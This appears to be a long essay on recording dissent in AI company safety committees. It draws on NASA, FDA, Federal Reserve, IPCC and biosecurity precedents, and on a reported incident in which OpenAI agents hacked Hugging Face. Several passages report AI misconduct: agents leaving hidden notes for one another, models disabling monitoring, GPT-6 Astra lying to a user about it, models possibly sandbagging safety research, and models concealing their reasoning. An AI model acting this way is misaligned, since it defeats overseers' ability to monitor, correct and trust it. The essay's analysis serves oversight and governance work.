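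It is still not public whether any of these warnings reached the Safety and Security Committee. Not For Private Gain has also asked how the committee responded, if it was told. If the committee's part-time members were not told, they could not have used their power to halt work in response to the warnings.

The courts may eventually answer some of these questions. In August the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), from a group of state attorneys general, demanded that OpenAI preserve all records of concerns, complaints and recommendations about safeguards in testing. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI company has found, according to CBS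 News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Similar incidents at other companies are relevant to how much blame OpenAI deserves, but they don't explain why the warnings went no further.

### NASA's formal dissents

David Robinson, who led OpenAI's safety transparency work before leaving the company, argues that AI developers should learn from fields such as aviation and nuclear engineering, which developed their procedures after fatal accidents. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* summarises his complaint that OpenAI tends to fix problems only after they appear.

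NASA did not fully change its procedures until after a second disaster. In February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing another seven astronauts. Foam had struck a wing at launch, and engineers wanted photographs of the wing during the flight, but managers did not obtain them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended a technical authority, independent of the shuttle programme, that would be responsible for the technical requirements and decide on any waiver of them.

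NASA now has technical authorities for engineering, safety and health. They report through their own chain of command to the head of the agency, and the programmes they check do not control their funding. A manager in Mulloy's position could no longer waive a safety requirement alone. When a decision leaves some risk to human life, the technical authority must agree, the manager must formally accept the risk, and the people who will bear it, or someone who speaks for them, must consent. AI companies have no similar requirement for consent, and it is hard to see who could give it on behalf of everyone a model might harm.

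Any member of a NASA team can also file a formal dissent. The two sides write a joint document setting out the facts they agree on, where they differ and what each recommends. It goes to the next level of management, and the dissenter can appeal from there as far as the NASA administrator. If this process had existed in 1986, Boisjoly's objection could have reached higher management in his own words, rather than as Reinartz's report that the matter was closed. Writing down the agreed facts might also have shown that a comparison with undamaged flights was missing.

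In June 2006, before the shuttle Discovery's second flight after the Columbia accident, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching because foam might still break off the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their objections in full and decided to launch anyway. Scolese and O'Connor did not press the matter because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely. That doesn't prove Griffin was right, but unlike Moore, he knew about the objections he was overruling.

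The procedure has a weakness when time is short. A programme manager who disagrees with a technical authority can go ahead "at risk" while more senior officials consider the dispute, as long as the manager informs the next level. This avoids needless delay when engineers can reverse a design choice later. But if the same rule applied to a training run, the side that wants to continue could do so before the dispute was settled.

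### Differing opinions at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear power stations, gives its staff two ways to object. Before the agency adopts a document, an employee can refuse to concur and attach the reasons. After the agency takes a position, an employee can file a differing professional opinion. A small panel that took no part in the original decision examines the opinion, and the employee can propose one of the panel's members. A senior official then decides, and the employee can appeal to the head of the agency's staff. The agency can publish the file if the employee wants it to.

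In 2013 Michael Peck, a former senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon power station in California, filed an opinion arguing that the station should shut down until its owner showed that the plant could withstand shaking from nearby faults. The panel disagreed with him, and the agency rejected his appeal in September 2014, more than a year after he filed the opinion. The plant kept running throughout. Peck received a reasoned answer from people who had studied the question, and outsiders could read both sides.

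In 2016, seven of the agency's engineers petitioned it as private citizens, using a procedure open to the public, because they thought it was acting too slowly on an electrical weakness at nearly all American reactors.

An AI company could copy the independent panel and the published file, but not the timetable, because a year-long process would outlast several generations of models. The company would need a panel that could report within days, and it would need to stop the disputed work in the meantime. The split board's ten-day halt could provide that pause if engineers as well as directors could ask for it.

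### Anonymous reports

Objecting by name takes some courage, so AI companies also offer anonymous channels. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let staff anonymously report possible breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and complaints about that officer could go to the board. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to let employees who work on serious safety risks report dangers anonymously. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation, and share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter.

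This gives engineers a legal route to the board that managers cannot simply close, but it is badly suited to early warnings. The law covers catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. An engineer who saw agents leaving one another notes in May would probably not have considered that a catastrophic risk. Even if the engineer had reported it, a quarterly summary might not have reached the directors before the break-in. Anonymity also offers little protection in a small team, where colleagues can often guess who knew about a problem. There is little public evidence on how often staff use these channels or what comes of their reports.

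### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

Outside evaluators can look for problems that nobody has reported. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give a team from an organisation such as METR continuing access similar to an employee's. These embedded evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and committed Anthropic to hosting such a team whatever its competitors did.

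Anthropic reached an agreement with METR in October that covers Anthropic's offices, hardware and internal tools. Its staff are supposed to share information freely with the evaluators, except in a few categories, including the designs, or architectures, of its models. Anthropic considers the risk of leaks too high, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation republished by the Hindustan Times. The exception is understandable because these designs are among a company's most valuable secrets. But some designs could make a model's reasoning much harder to read, and an evaluator who can't see the design may not know how far to trust monitoring that depends on reading that reasoning.

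OpenAI's experience shows how much the terms of access matter. Two METR staff and one Redwood researcher worked at its offices for a total of six days to produce METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. The larger restriction was that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the attack but leaves out the sighting in May, the advice in June and the outage of early July. The public therefore has an independent account of how the models behaved, but has to rely on OpenAI for most of the information about what its staff knew.

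METR has since called for independent investigations that trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and judge whether the company's remedies would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI has also run a pilot in which METR and Redwood staff assessed its safety systems from inside, but that METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings.

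Embedded evaluators would have had a better chance than the August investigators of catching the problem in May, because they would already have been in the building. They can't read everything a large company produces, so they depend on employees to tell them where to look. They also have no veto. If their findings go only to the executives who invited them, a board could remain as uninformed as Moore was. The agreement should therefore let evaluators report to the directors without asking permission.

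### The dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation. All three had been pressing OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning readable so that monitors could catch misbehaviour.

The dismissals followed an inquiry into a suspected leak. A press report in September had described a new design, used in Astra, that improved performance but made some of the model's reasoning harder to see. OpenAI suspected the three of passing design details to Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who had taken part in the August investigation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages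 with Greenblatt to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI dismissed all three.

OpenAI says the three broke clear rules on sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the company's research leaders said the inquiry had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described publicly. They also said that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that it would go ahead with embedding outside assessors. The company gave no details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

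The researchers deny leaking anything. Korbak said the only reason he was given was how he had communicated with METR, and that he received no examples and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he was actually fired for his warnings about monitoring. Balesni said the company had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations.

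Nobody outside the company can tell which account is right, and the two are partly compatible. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its designs, and disappearing messages would make any leak inquiry harder. The researchers could also have reasonably believed that their work required frank conversations with METR. Past events make some observers less willing to trust OpenAI. In 2024 it dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak that he disputed. Aschenbrenner claims the real reason was that he had taken security concerns to the board, and Mowshowitz finds this credible in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. The same year, OpenAI withdrew exit agreements under which departing staff who criticised the company could lose shares they had already earned.

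Whoever is right, colleagues who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe, and the cautious response is to have fewer of them. Wang said she worried that staff would be too afraid to tell auditors what was really happening, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. In the example above, suppose that fear lowers the share of unsafe projects that engineers object to from 90 to 80 per cent. The chance that a project without objections is unsafe then doubles to 2.4 per cent, which is over the limit, even if every objection they make reaches the board.

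On 8 October the researchers wrote to the Safety and Security Committee. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed auditors, to preserve the ability to monitor its models, to support open discussion with outside safety researchers, and to write rules on how employees may work with external organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations. Mowshowitz replied that a company would say this whether or not it meant it, and he regards the written rules as an early test of whether OpenAI did. Such rules would protect the company's secrets as well as its staff, because someone who ignored them could no longer claim to have been confused about what was allowed.

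SB 53 forbids retaliation against safety staff who report a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to investigate. It does not cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR. Companies that invite evaluators could extend the same protection to those reports by contract, and let their safety committee review any dismissal of an employee who works with the evaluators.

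### When the evidence comes from AI systems

Some safety evidence now passes through an AI system before any person sees it. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's new monitoring system sends suspicious activity to automated investigators, which examine the whole sequence of events. AI models also write and run many of the experiments that safety staff rely on.

That reliance is risky if the models do not report their work honestly. According to The Hans India, OpenAI has disclosed two cases in which its models disabled monitoring systems while carrying out tasks, and in one of them GPT-6 Astra lied to the user about it. A model that helps with safety research could also do poor work without disclosing it.

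A safety team that received such work might wrongly conclude that a promising safeguard was ineffective, and report that in good faith. The mistake could then reach the people who decide without anyone suppressing an objection. Companies can partly guard against this by having people repeat a sample of the experiments themselves.

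## Whether a panel's vote shows what its members think

Even when every warning reaches a committee, its vote may not show what the members believe. Suppose all five members of a safety committee agree that researchers can use a new model "with appropriate safeguards". They may each have studied the evidence and concluded that the model is safe. Or two of them may have kept quiet about their doubts because the others sounded confident. They may also have agreed only on the wording, because one member thinks "appropriate safeguards" means computers without internet access and another thinks it means a weekly check of the logs.

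An outsider would see five votes in favour in every case. Asking each member separately before the meeting would reveal the doubts that two of them later kept to themselves. Only a more specific question, such as whether the model may send emails, would show that members understand the safeguards differently.

In 1951, a board of senior American intelligence analysts agreed that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". When one of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. Anthropic's August Risk Report used the phrase "somewhat likely" for the chance that safeguards would stop a badly misaligned model from causing a catastrophe. The two executives who approved the report could likewise have meant quite different odds by that phrase.

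### Facts that only one member knows

Members can also sincerely agree on the wrong answer because nobody mentions the facts that would change their minds. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C had four of each. The rest of each profile was neutral.

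In some groups, every member read everything. In the others, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, and a different two from everyone else. Together, the four members still had the complete profile, and the researchers had warned them that their information might differ. Only 18 per cent of these groups chose A, compared with 83 per cent of the groups in which everyone had read everything.

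In one version of the experiment, the way information was split among the students favoured B, and discussion made their judgements slightly worse. Before talking, 61 per cent preferred B and 25 per cent preferred A. Afterwards, 75 per cent preferred B and 20 per cent preferred A.

Stasser and Titus explain this partly by probability. If each person has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all four know has a 76 per cent chance of coming up, compared with 30 per cent for a fact that only one knows. People also tend to mention facts that support the candidate they already prefer.

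Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies of this kind, covering more than 3,000 groups. Groups whose information was split among members were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups in which every member had all of it. The groups with split information did better when they discussed more of the facts that only one member had.

Initial disagreement did not help groups choose the best candidate in the 1985 experiment, but it did in later ones, even when nobody preferred that candidate at first. Other experiments suggest that almost half of groups would still choose wrongly if their members shared every fact, because people judge new facts in light of their existing preferences.

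These were mostly low-stakes exercises, and a safety committee whose members know one another's specialities may do better. But its information is often split in the same way. For example, everyone may have read the summary of the test results, while only the head of security knows about a strange outage and only one evaluator has seen the model leave notes for other agents. A secret ballot before the meeting would not reveal the problem, because every member would sincerely vote to approve. The chair should therefore ask each member in advance for facts as well as opinions, starting with anything the others may not have seen.

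### Appointing someone to disagree

A committee with no dissenters can appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the majority whatever they personally think. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether this works as well as real disagreement. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes her experiment, in which participants considered how much compensation to award in a case. They read arguments that the researchers had written but attributed to other participants. Two of these fictitious participants agreed with the real one that the amount should be low, and in some groups a third argued for a high amount.

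Some participants believed the third person was sincere, while others knew that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical, so any difference in responses had to come from what participants believed about the speaker. Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers separated original ideas from paraphrases of what others had said. In Nemeth's early work, a devil's advocate mainly prompted people to think of more support for their existing view.

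Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, measured the number and quality of the solutions people thought of. They tried three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion nobody knew, one who was known to disagree with the assigned argument, and one who was known to agree with it. A real dissenter worked better than all three. The most surprising difference is with the third kind, because that advocate believed the argument too. People may find it easier to dismiss an objection when they know that somebody asked for it.

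Having a devil's advocate can still be better than having none. *Uncovering hidden profiles* found that groups with one made better decisions than groups that simply talked, but also had more personal conflict. The benefit may shrink when the important facts are harder to uncover. This is compatible with the finding by Nemeth and colleagues, who compared a devil's advocate with a real dissenter rather than with free discussion. An AI company that knows which of its evaluators doubts a model should invite that evaluator to the meeting before asking someone without doubts to play devil's advocate.

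### Voting in turn or all at once

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts for advice on difficult new drugs but makes the final decision itself. Until 2007, members voted aloud, one after another. At a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx, the member who went first said, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question."

In *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (2021), Newham and Midjord studied 10,466 votes on 813 questions put to FDA committees. The committees were unanimous on 48 per cent of questions when members voted in turn, and on 29 per cent after the FDA had them vote simultaneously. Members may vote the same way because they have seen the same strong evidence, so Newham and Midjord built a statistical model to separate that from copying. They estimate that about half the members took earlier votes into account, and that about 9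 per cent of votes would have gone the other way if the member had not heard the earlier ones. Temporary members were more likely than regular ones to be swayed by earlier votes.

Even a small amount of copying among panel members can make unanimous votes much more common. In simulations of an evenly balanced question, a small share of copied votes raised the proportion of unanimous results from 9 to 25 per cent.

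Copying can also be reasonable. In the earlier example of five independent members, suppose four have approved a project aloud and the fifth has seen a warning. The chance of disaster is then 0.8 per cent, below the limit of 2 per cent, so the fifth member can justifiably approve. But the record shows five approvals and no warning. A board that treated these approvals as five independent judgements would put the risk at 0.08 per cent, about a tenth of the correct figure.

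Under the FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008), the chair first asks for every member's views and settles what the question means. Members then all vote at once, with no discussion during the vote. Someone reads out the names and votes, and members can explain their votes. The FDA considered secret ballots generally unsuitable because it thought the public should know what each expert advised.

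The switch to simultaneous voting may have improved the discussion as well as the vote. In *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, the business researchers Tian Heong Chan and Panos Markou analysed transcripts of 563 FDA meetings from 1999 to 2016. After the switch, members covered more subjects, asked one another more questions and shared the speaking time more equally. In Goizueta Business School's *Why Simultaneous Voting Makes for Good Decisions*, Chan explains that people who expect to hear everyone's reasons during the vote have less need to ask for them beforehand. The broader discussion accounted for about half of the fall in unanimity.

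Committees also seem to have made fewer serious mistakes.

| | Voting in turn | Voting simultaneously |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a unanimous vote | 45% | 26% |
| Drugs the committee recommended | 67% | 72% |
| Approved drugs later withdrawn or discontinued | 6 of 70 | 5 of 145 |
| Drugs approved without a boxed warning (the FDA's strongest) that later received one | 14 of 43 | 6 of 68 |

The committees recommended a slightly larger share of drugs after the switch than before, so refusing more drugs does not explain their better safety record. But every committee switched at the same time, so there is no comparison group, and the FDA was also tightening its conflict-of-interest rules. There has also been less time for the dangers of later drugs to emerge. When Chan and Markou allowed for this, new boxed warnings had still clearly fallen, but there were too few withdrawals to be sure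 whether those had fallen too.

Their results also complicate the estimate of copying. Newham and Midjord used the simultaneous votes to work out how members vote when they can't copy anyone. If members also began to learn more from the discussion once they voted simultaneously, the estimate may count some of the effect of that learning as copying.

Voting simultaneously does not remove every influence on members' votes. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* found that in split votes on a heart-device panel, members who spoke later were more often in the minority, even when everyone voted at once. If they had simply copied earlier speakers, they would have been in the majority more often, so something else about the speaking order must matter. A chair could draw the order at random so that the same people don't always speak last.

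A yes-or-no vote also hides how sure each member is, a concern that prompted *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members*. Even a good ballot can't correct a biased choice of members, because people chosen for their shared view can vote alike without copying one another. In 2025 the FDA held two separate "expert panels", on antidepressants in pregnancy and on hormone therapy, which critics called one-sided, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*.

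### Publishing the Federal Reserve's discussions

Unlike FDA committees, a safety committee at an AI company meets in private. The US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee is good evidence of how members of a private body behave when they learn that outsiders will read what they say. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993 the chair, Alan Greenspan, revealed that the archives held full transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish them with a five-year delay.

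Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would reduce the meetings to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), the economist Ellen Meade and the political scientist David Stasavage compared meetings before and after the change. Greenspan usually proposed an interest rate, the other members responded, and then those with a vote that year voted. After 1993, members were less likely to object aloud to Greenspan's proposal.

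Meade and Stasavage found no such change in the votes, which the Federal Reserve had published all along. Before 1993, some members had argued against a proposal and then voted for it, so the published votes understated the disagreement. Afterwards, members' words and votes matched more often, partly because members had stopped voicing objections.

This does not prove that the decisions got worse. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) used software to sort the transcripts by subject and compared newer members with experienced ones. Newer members have more to gain or lose from their reputation, so publicity should affect them more.

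Hansen and colleagues found both a benefit and a drawback. When the committee discussed the state of the economy, for which members can prepare, newer members covered more subjects and used more figures. When it discussed what to do about interest rates, they interrupted less, covered fewer subjects and used less language of disagreement. The paper calls the extra preparation "discipline" and the reluctance to stand out "conformity". It also measures influence by whose subjects other members later took up. Newer members became more influential, which suggests that discipline mattered at least as much as conformity. However, influence over the conversation is only an indirect sign of better decisions.

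Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, tried to estimate how often members recommended the right policy. In their model, publicity reduced dissent but made correct recommendations more likely on average. Members wanted outsiders to think them competent and unbiased, so they held back their personal leanings towards higher or lower interest rates. Some of the dissent that publicity removed had therefore come from bias, and losing it did no harm.

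Publicity reduced mistakes in recessions but increased them in booms, and its overall effect was positive if both kinds of mistake were equally bad. On an AI safety committee, one kind may be much worse than the other. If publicity prevented several needless delays but caused one more dangerous approval, the committee would make fewer mistakes but could do more harm.

Publicity can also distort a discussion in the other direction. Hansen and colleagues describe theories in which members who are confident of their ability exaggerate their differences to look clever. Members may also have their real argument unrecorded, before the official meeting, so that a published transcript would show a calm discussion among people who had already settled the matter.

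### Named votes at the Bank of England

The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee treats public disagreement as normal. It has nine members with one vote each, and the Bank publishes each member's vote on the day it announces the decision. Since November 2025 it has also published a short explanation under each member's name. Hansen and colleagues note that in 2014 the Bank published minutes but not transcripts. It has since begun to release transcripts in part, after an eight-year delay.

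In August 2005 the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee voted five to four to cut interest rates. The governor, Mervyn King, voted against the cut, but the Bank carried it out and he stayed in office for another eight years.

In August 2025, four members of the committee wanted to cut rates by a quarter of a percentage point, four wanted no change, and one, Alan Taylor, wanted a cut of half a point. For the first time, the committee had to vote twice. In the second vote Taylor backed the smaller cut, which passed five to four. Someone who saw only that final count would not have known that one of the five had wanted a larger cut, and an announcement of the decision alone would not even have shown that the committee was divided.

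If two members of an AI committee want to release a model, two want to wait three months and one wants to stop work on it entirely, the committee might vote three to two to wait. That vote would hide the most serious objection, so the minutes should record each member's first choice.

The comparison has limits. A governor of the Bank of England does not own the Bank, and members serve fixed terms. They also vote again within weeks, so they can correct many mistakes. An employee who publicly opposes a model release that the chief executive wants has less protection and may not get a second chance.

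### When experts have to agree on a report

Some panels don't vote and instead look for wording everyone can accept. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the best-known example. Scientists write its reports, and governments approve the summary line by line.

In its 2007 report, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. Those figures left out the possibility that the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets would begin to flow much faster, because scientists did not yet know how to model that. The previous report, in 2001, had projected a rise of up to 88 centimetres, so a reader comparing the two could easily have thought that the danger had shrunk.

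Michael Oppenheimer, Brian O'Neill, Mort Webster and Shardul Agrawala criticised the IPCC's reliance on consensus in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007). They accepted that consensus had helped the IPCC persuade governments that humans were warming the climate. But they argued that governments, once persuaded, also needed to know about unlikely disasters and disagreements among experts. A search for consensus tends to favour results that several climate models share, but those models can all contain the same mistake, just as several evaluators can all make the same one. Oppenheimer and his colleagues wanted the IPCC to give more weight to other evidence, including observations, records of the distant past and the separately recorded judgements of individual experts.

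Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired the IPCC's scientific working group, replied in 2008 with several of the report's other authors. They pointed out that the report had openly said that larger rises were possible and that scientists understood the ice too poorly to give an upper limit, so inventing a number would have suggested knowledge that nobody had.

Solomon and colleagues were right about what the report contained. But people repeat a figure from a table more often than the caveat beside it, and leaving out a number can also mislead readers who assume the remaining numbers are complete. The IPCC later moved some way towards its critics' position. In its 2021 report, it gave a likely range and added that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions were very high, though it labelled that possibility as low confidence.

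The IPCC's problem could easily arise in an AI company's risk report. Suppose the evaluators agree on how much a model helps with cyberattacks but disagree about whether it can hide its abilities. If the report gives a figure for the first risk and a carefully worded paragraph about the second, a director may remember only the figure. The report should give each evaluator's estimate of the disputed risk, even if the estimates range from 1 to 30 per cent.

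### Comparing the designs

The main ways of recording disagreement reveal different things, so a committee can combine them.

| Design | What it reveals | What it misses or costs |
|---|---|---|
| Private written estimates before discussion | Doubts that members may later drop | Facts that nobody has shared |
| Simultaneous ballot | Each member's view before they know how others voted | Pressure during the discussion; how sure members are |
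| Votes published by name | Who is responsible for the decision | May frighten members whose jobs are at risk |
| Minority report | Why some members disagreed | Takes time; critics and lawyers can quote it |
| Delayed publication of the discussion | How members reached the decision | Comes too late to change it |

Written estimates take little effort and reveal more than a vote. Suppose five panel members agree to refuse any project with more than a 2 per cent chance of disaster. If their estimates for a project are 1.8, 1.8, 1.9, 1.9 and 2.1 per cent, they vote four to one to approve it. If their estimates are 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 and 30 per cent, the vote is the same. In the first case the members nearly agree, and more discussion would probably change little. In the second, one member either has made a mistake or knows something the others don't, and the panel should find out which before it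 votes.

Members should write their estimates before they hear from the chair, and someone other than the chair should collect them. The committee can then see the estimates without names and discuss the largest differences. After the discussion, members vote simultaneously and write a second estimate. If a member has lowered an estimate from 30 per cent to 1 per cent, the minutes should record the reason. A new test result would be a good reason. A member who can't give a reason may have given in to pressure from the others.

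A minority report preserves an argument that a vote count leaves out. The commission that investigated the Challenger accident issued a unanimous report, but one member, the physicist Richard Feynman, insisted on adding an appendix of personal observations. Readers remember the appendix at least as well as the main report. Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

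Dissenters need time and help to write a useful minority report. A part-time director with two days to object can't write a detailed analysis of a model unless the company's evaluators are free to help. The right to publish a minority report may also make members less willing to compromise, since they can explain their position to the public instead of persuading their colleagues.

It would make sense to publish directors' votes by name but give the board the staff's estimates without names. Directors have good reason to read the evidence carefully if the public will see how they voted, whereas an engineer who knows that the chief executive will see their estimate has a reason to write a lower number. Chan and Markou suggest that speaking up may be riskier on permanent committees inside an organisation than on the FDA's panels, whose members are outsiders and leave afterwards. Procedures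 that protect dissent could therefore be more useful inside a company than at the FDA.

### What AI companies disclose

No leading AI company appears to have published a vote count or a minority opinion on a capability decision. In its announcements in the second half of 2026, OpenAI did not even identify who had made each decision.

The proceedings of OpenAI's SSC are confidential. In an interview for *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, declined to say whether it had ever had to halt or change a release. The public learned of its two formal requests for delay only because Kolter had to testify in court six months later. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the members agreed about those requests. According to O'Brien, the committee then had four members, so it could have split evenly. Paul Christiano's appointment would make it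 five if nobody has left.

Two executives must both approve each of Anthropic's Risk Reports, so every approved report is unanimous, and the approvals can't show how close either executive came to refusing. If one had put the chance of disaster at 0.1 per cent and the other at 1.9 per cent, the public would see the same two approvals as if both had given the same estimate. Anthropic published criticism of its August report from one of its own AI models, and it could also publish objections from its staff.

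Outsiders have learned more about disagreement at these companies from the press. In November 2026, Business Standard summarised an Axios report that employees at both OpenAI and Anthropic were worried that their most advanced internal models might become too capable to release safely. Some thought the companies should restrict access to those models. Others questioned whether to keep training more capable ones before safety methods improved, so the disagreement was about development as well as release. Axios' sources also described internal models that seemed to conceal their reasoning or give misleading explanations of it.

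This reporting is evidence that not all staff agreed with the companies' public decisions. It is poor evidence of how many employees have doubts or how strong those doubts are, because people who talk to reporters are not a random sample. It also doesn't show whether anyone raised these concerns with the directors or whether any committee was divided. A company that published its own figures could correct an impression that overstates or understates the doubts.

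### Disclosure without exposing secrets

AI companies have good reasons to keep some evidence private. A detailed account of how a model evaded its monitors could help an attacker, and a description of the model's design could help a competitor. Publishing that a panel voted three to two would reveal neither. In 2012, an American biosecurity board announced that it had split 12 to 6 over publishing a dangerous flu experiment, and disclosing the count did not reveal how to repeat the experiment.

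A company could release information in stages, according to how sensitive it is and how useful it would be to outsiders at the time.

| When | What the company could publish |
|---|---|
| Within a week of the decision | What the committee decided, which directors voted each way, and any conditions |
| After three months | The range of risk estimates, and the minority's reasons without technical details |
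| After two years | An edited record of the discussion |

The Federal Reserve's experience supports publishing votes sooner than discussions. Members spoke fairly freely when the public could see their votes but not their words. A five-year delay in publishing discussions would be too long for AI, though, because a company may train several generations of models in that time.

Most objections can be written without revealing secrets. For example, the panel could report that two members thought the tests were too short to show whether the model recognised that it was being tested, without describing the tests. If an objection concerned a particular flaw in the monitors, the company could withhold the details until it had fixed the flaw. Executives who wanted the release should not make the final decision on what to remove. An outside evaluator with access to the full document could confirm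 that the public version is fair, much as METR stated what OpenAI had and had not removed from its report on the Hugging Face incident.

The company's lawyers would probably object to publishing directors' dissents. If a model later causes harm, a published warning from two directors would help anyone suing the company, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows that this risk is not just theoretical. Now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public, a divided vote on its next model could also affect its share price. Both concerns might lead directors not to write down their doubts, which would make the committee's records less honest than before. But courts can often demand private minutes too, and investors have a fair claim to know that some directors consider the company's main product dangerous.

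A company unwilling to name its directors could start by publishing the number of votes on each side. Outsiders could then see if a committee had approved 20 models in a row without a vote against. Given how often evaluators disagree, such a record would more likely mean that members with doubts were voting yes, or that the company settled its disputes before the committee met, than that all 20 models were clearly safe.

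## Expert panels and regulators outside the company

An outside expert or a government official has less to fear from the company than a director who may lose a seat for voting against a model, or an engineer who may lose a job for objecting. Outsiders can also bring evidence that the company lacks. In the earlier example, if a committee approves the model but its members all rely on one evaluation, the chance of disaster is 4 per cent, above the limit of just under 2 per cent. If an equally capable agency runs its own tests and also approves, the chance falls to 1.5 per cent and the company can go ahead.

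Outsiders depend on the developer for access, and they can't stop anything unless a law, a contract or control over funding lets them. American biologists faced both problems in 2011, when the government asked a panel of experts about two dangerous experiments.

### The bird flu papers

Two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu spreads among people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Publishing the experiments might help health officials recognise dangerous mutations in birds, but it might also show someone how to make the altered virus.

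White House security staff raised concerns about the manuscripts before *Science* and *Nature* published them. The health department then consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government on legitimate research that someone could misuse. The board had no legal power over the articles (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*).

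In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals leave out the details someone would need to repeat the experiments. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board's main reason was that the benefits to science and public health did not justify the risk of misuse. The following month, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to stop this kind of work for 60 days. They extended the pause repeatedly and ended it a year later.

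In February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication after a meeting at the World Health Organization. The American government then asked the board to consider revised manuscripts with more data. On 30 March the board unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 to do the same with Fouchier's. The health secretary accepted the advice, and both papers appeared by the end of June.

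The NSABB (2012) published its reasons along with the votes. The revised data did not seem to enable immediate misuse, and new evidence suggested that knowing the mutations could help officials track the virus. Ken Berns, a board member, gave another reason in *One Study, Two Paths*: the government had found no good way to send the missing details to the foreign scientists who needed them, and no agency would take on the job.

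That changed the members' options. In December they could recommend hiding the details from the public while sharing them with health officials. By March, hiding them from the public meant hiding them from many of those officials too. A member could therefore have changed their vote without changing their mind about the danger. Directors on a split board may likewise accept a plan they dislike if the default is worse.

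### A complaint about the agenda

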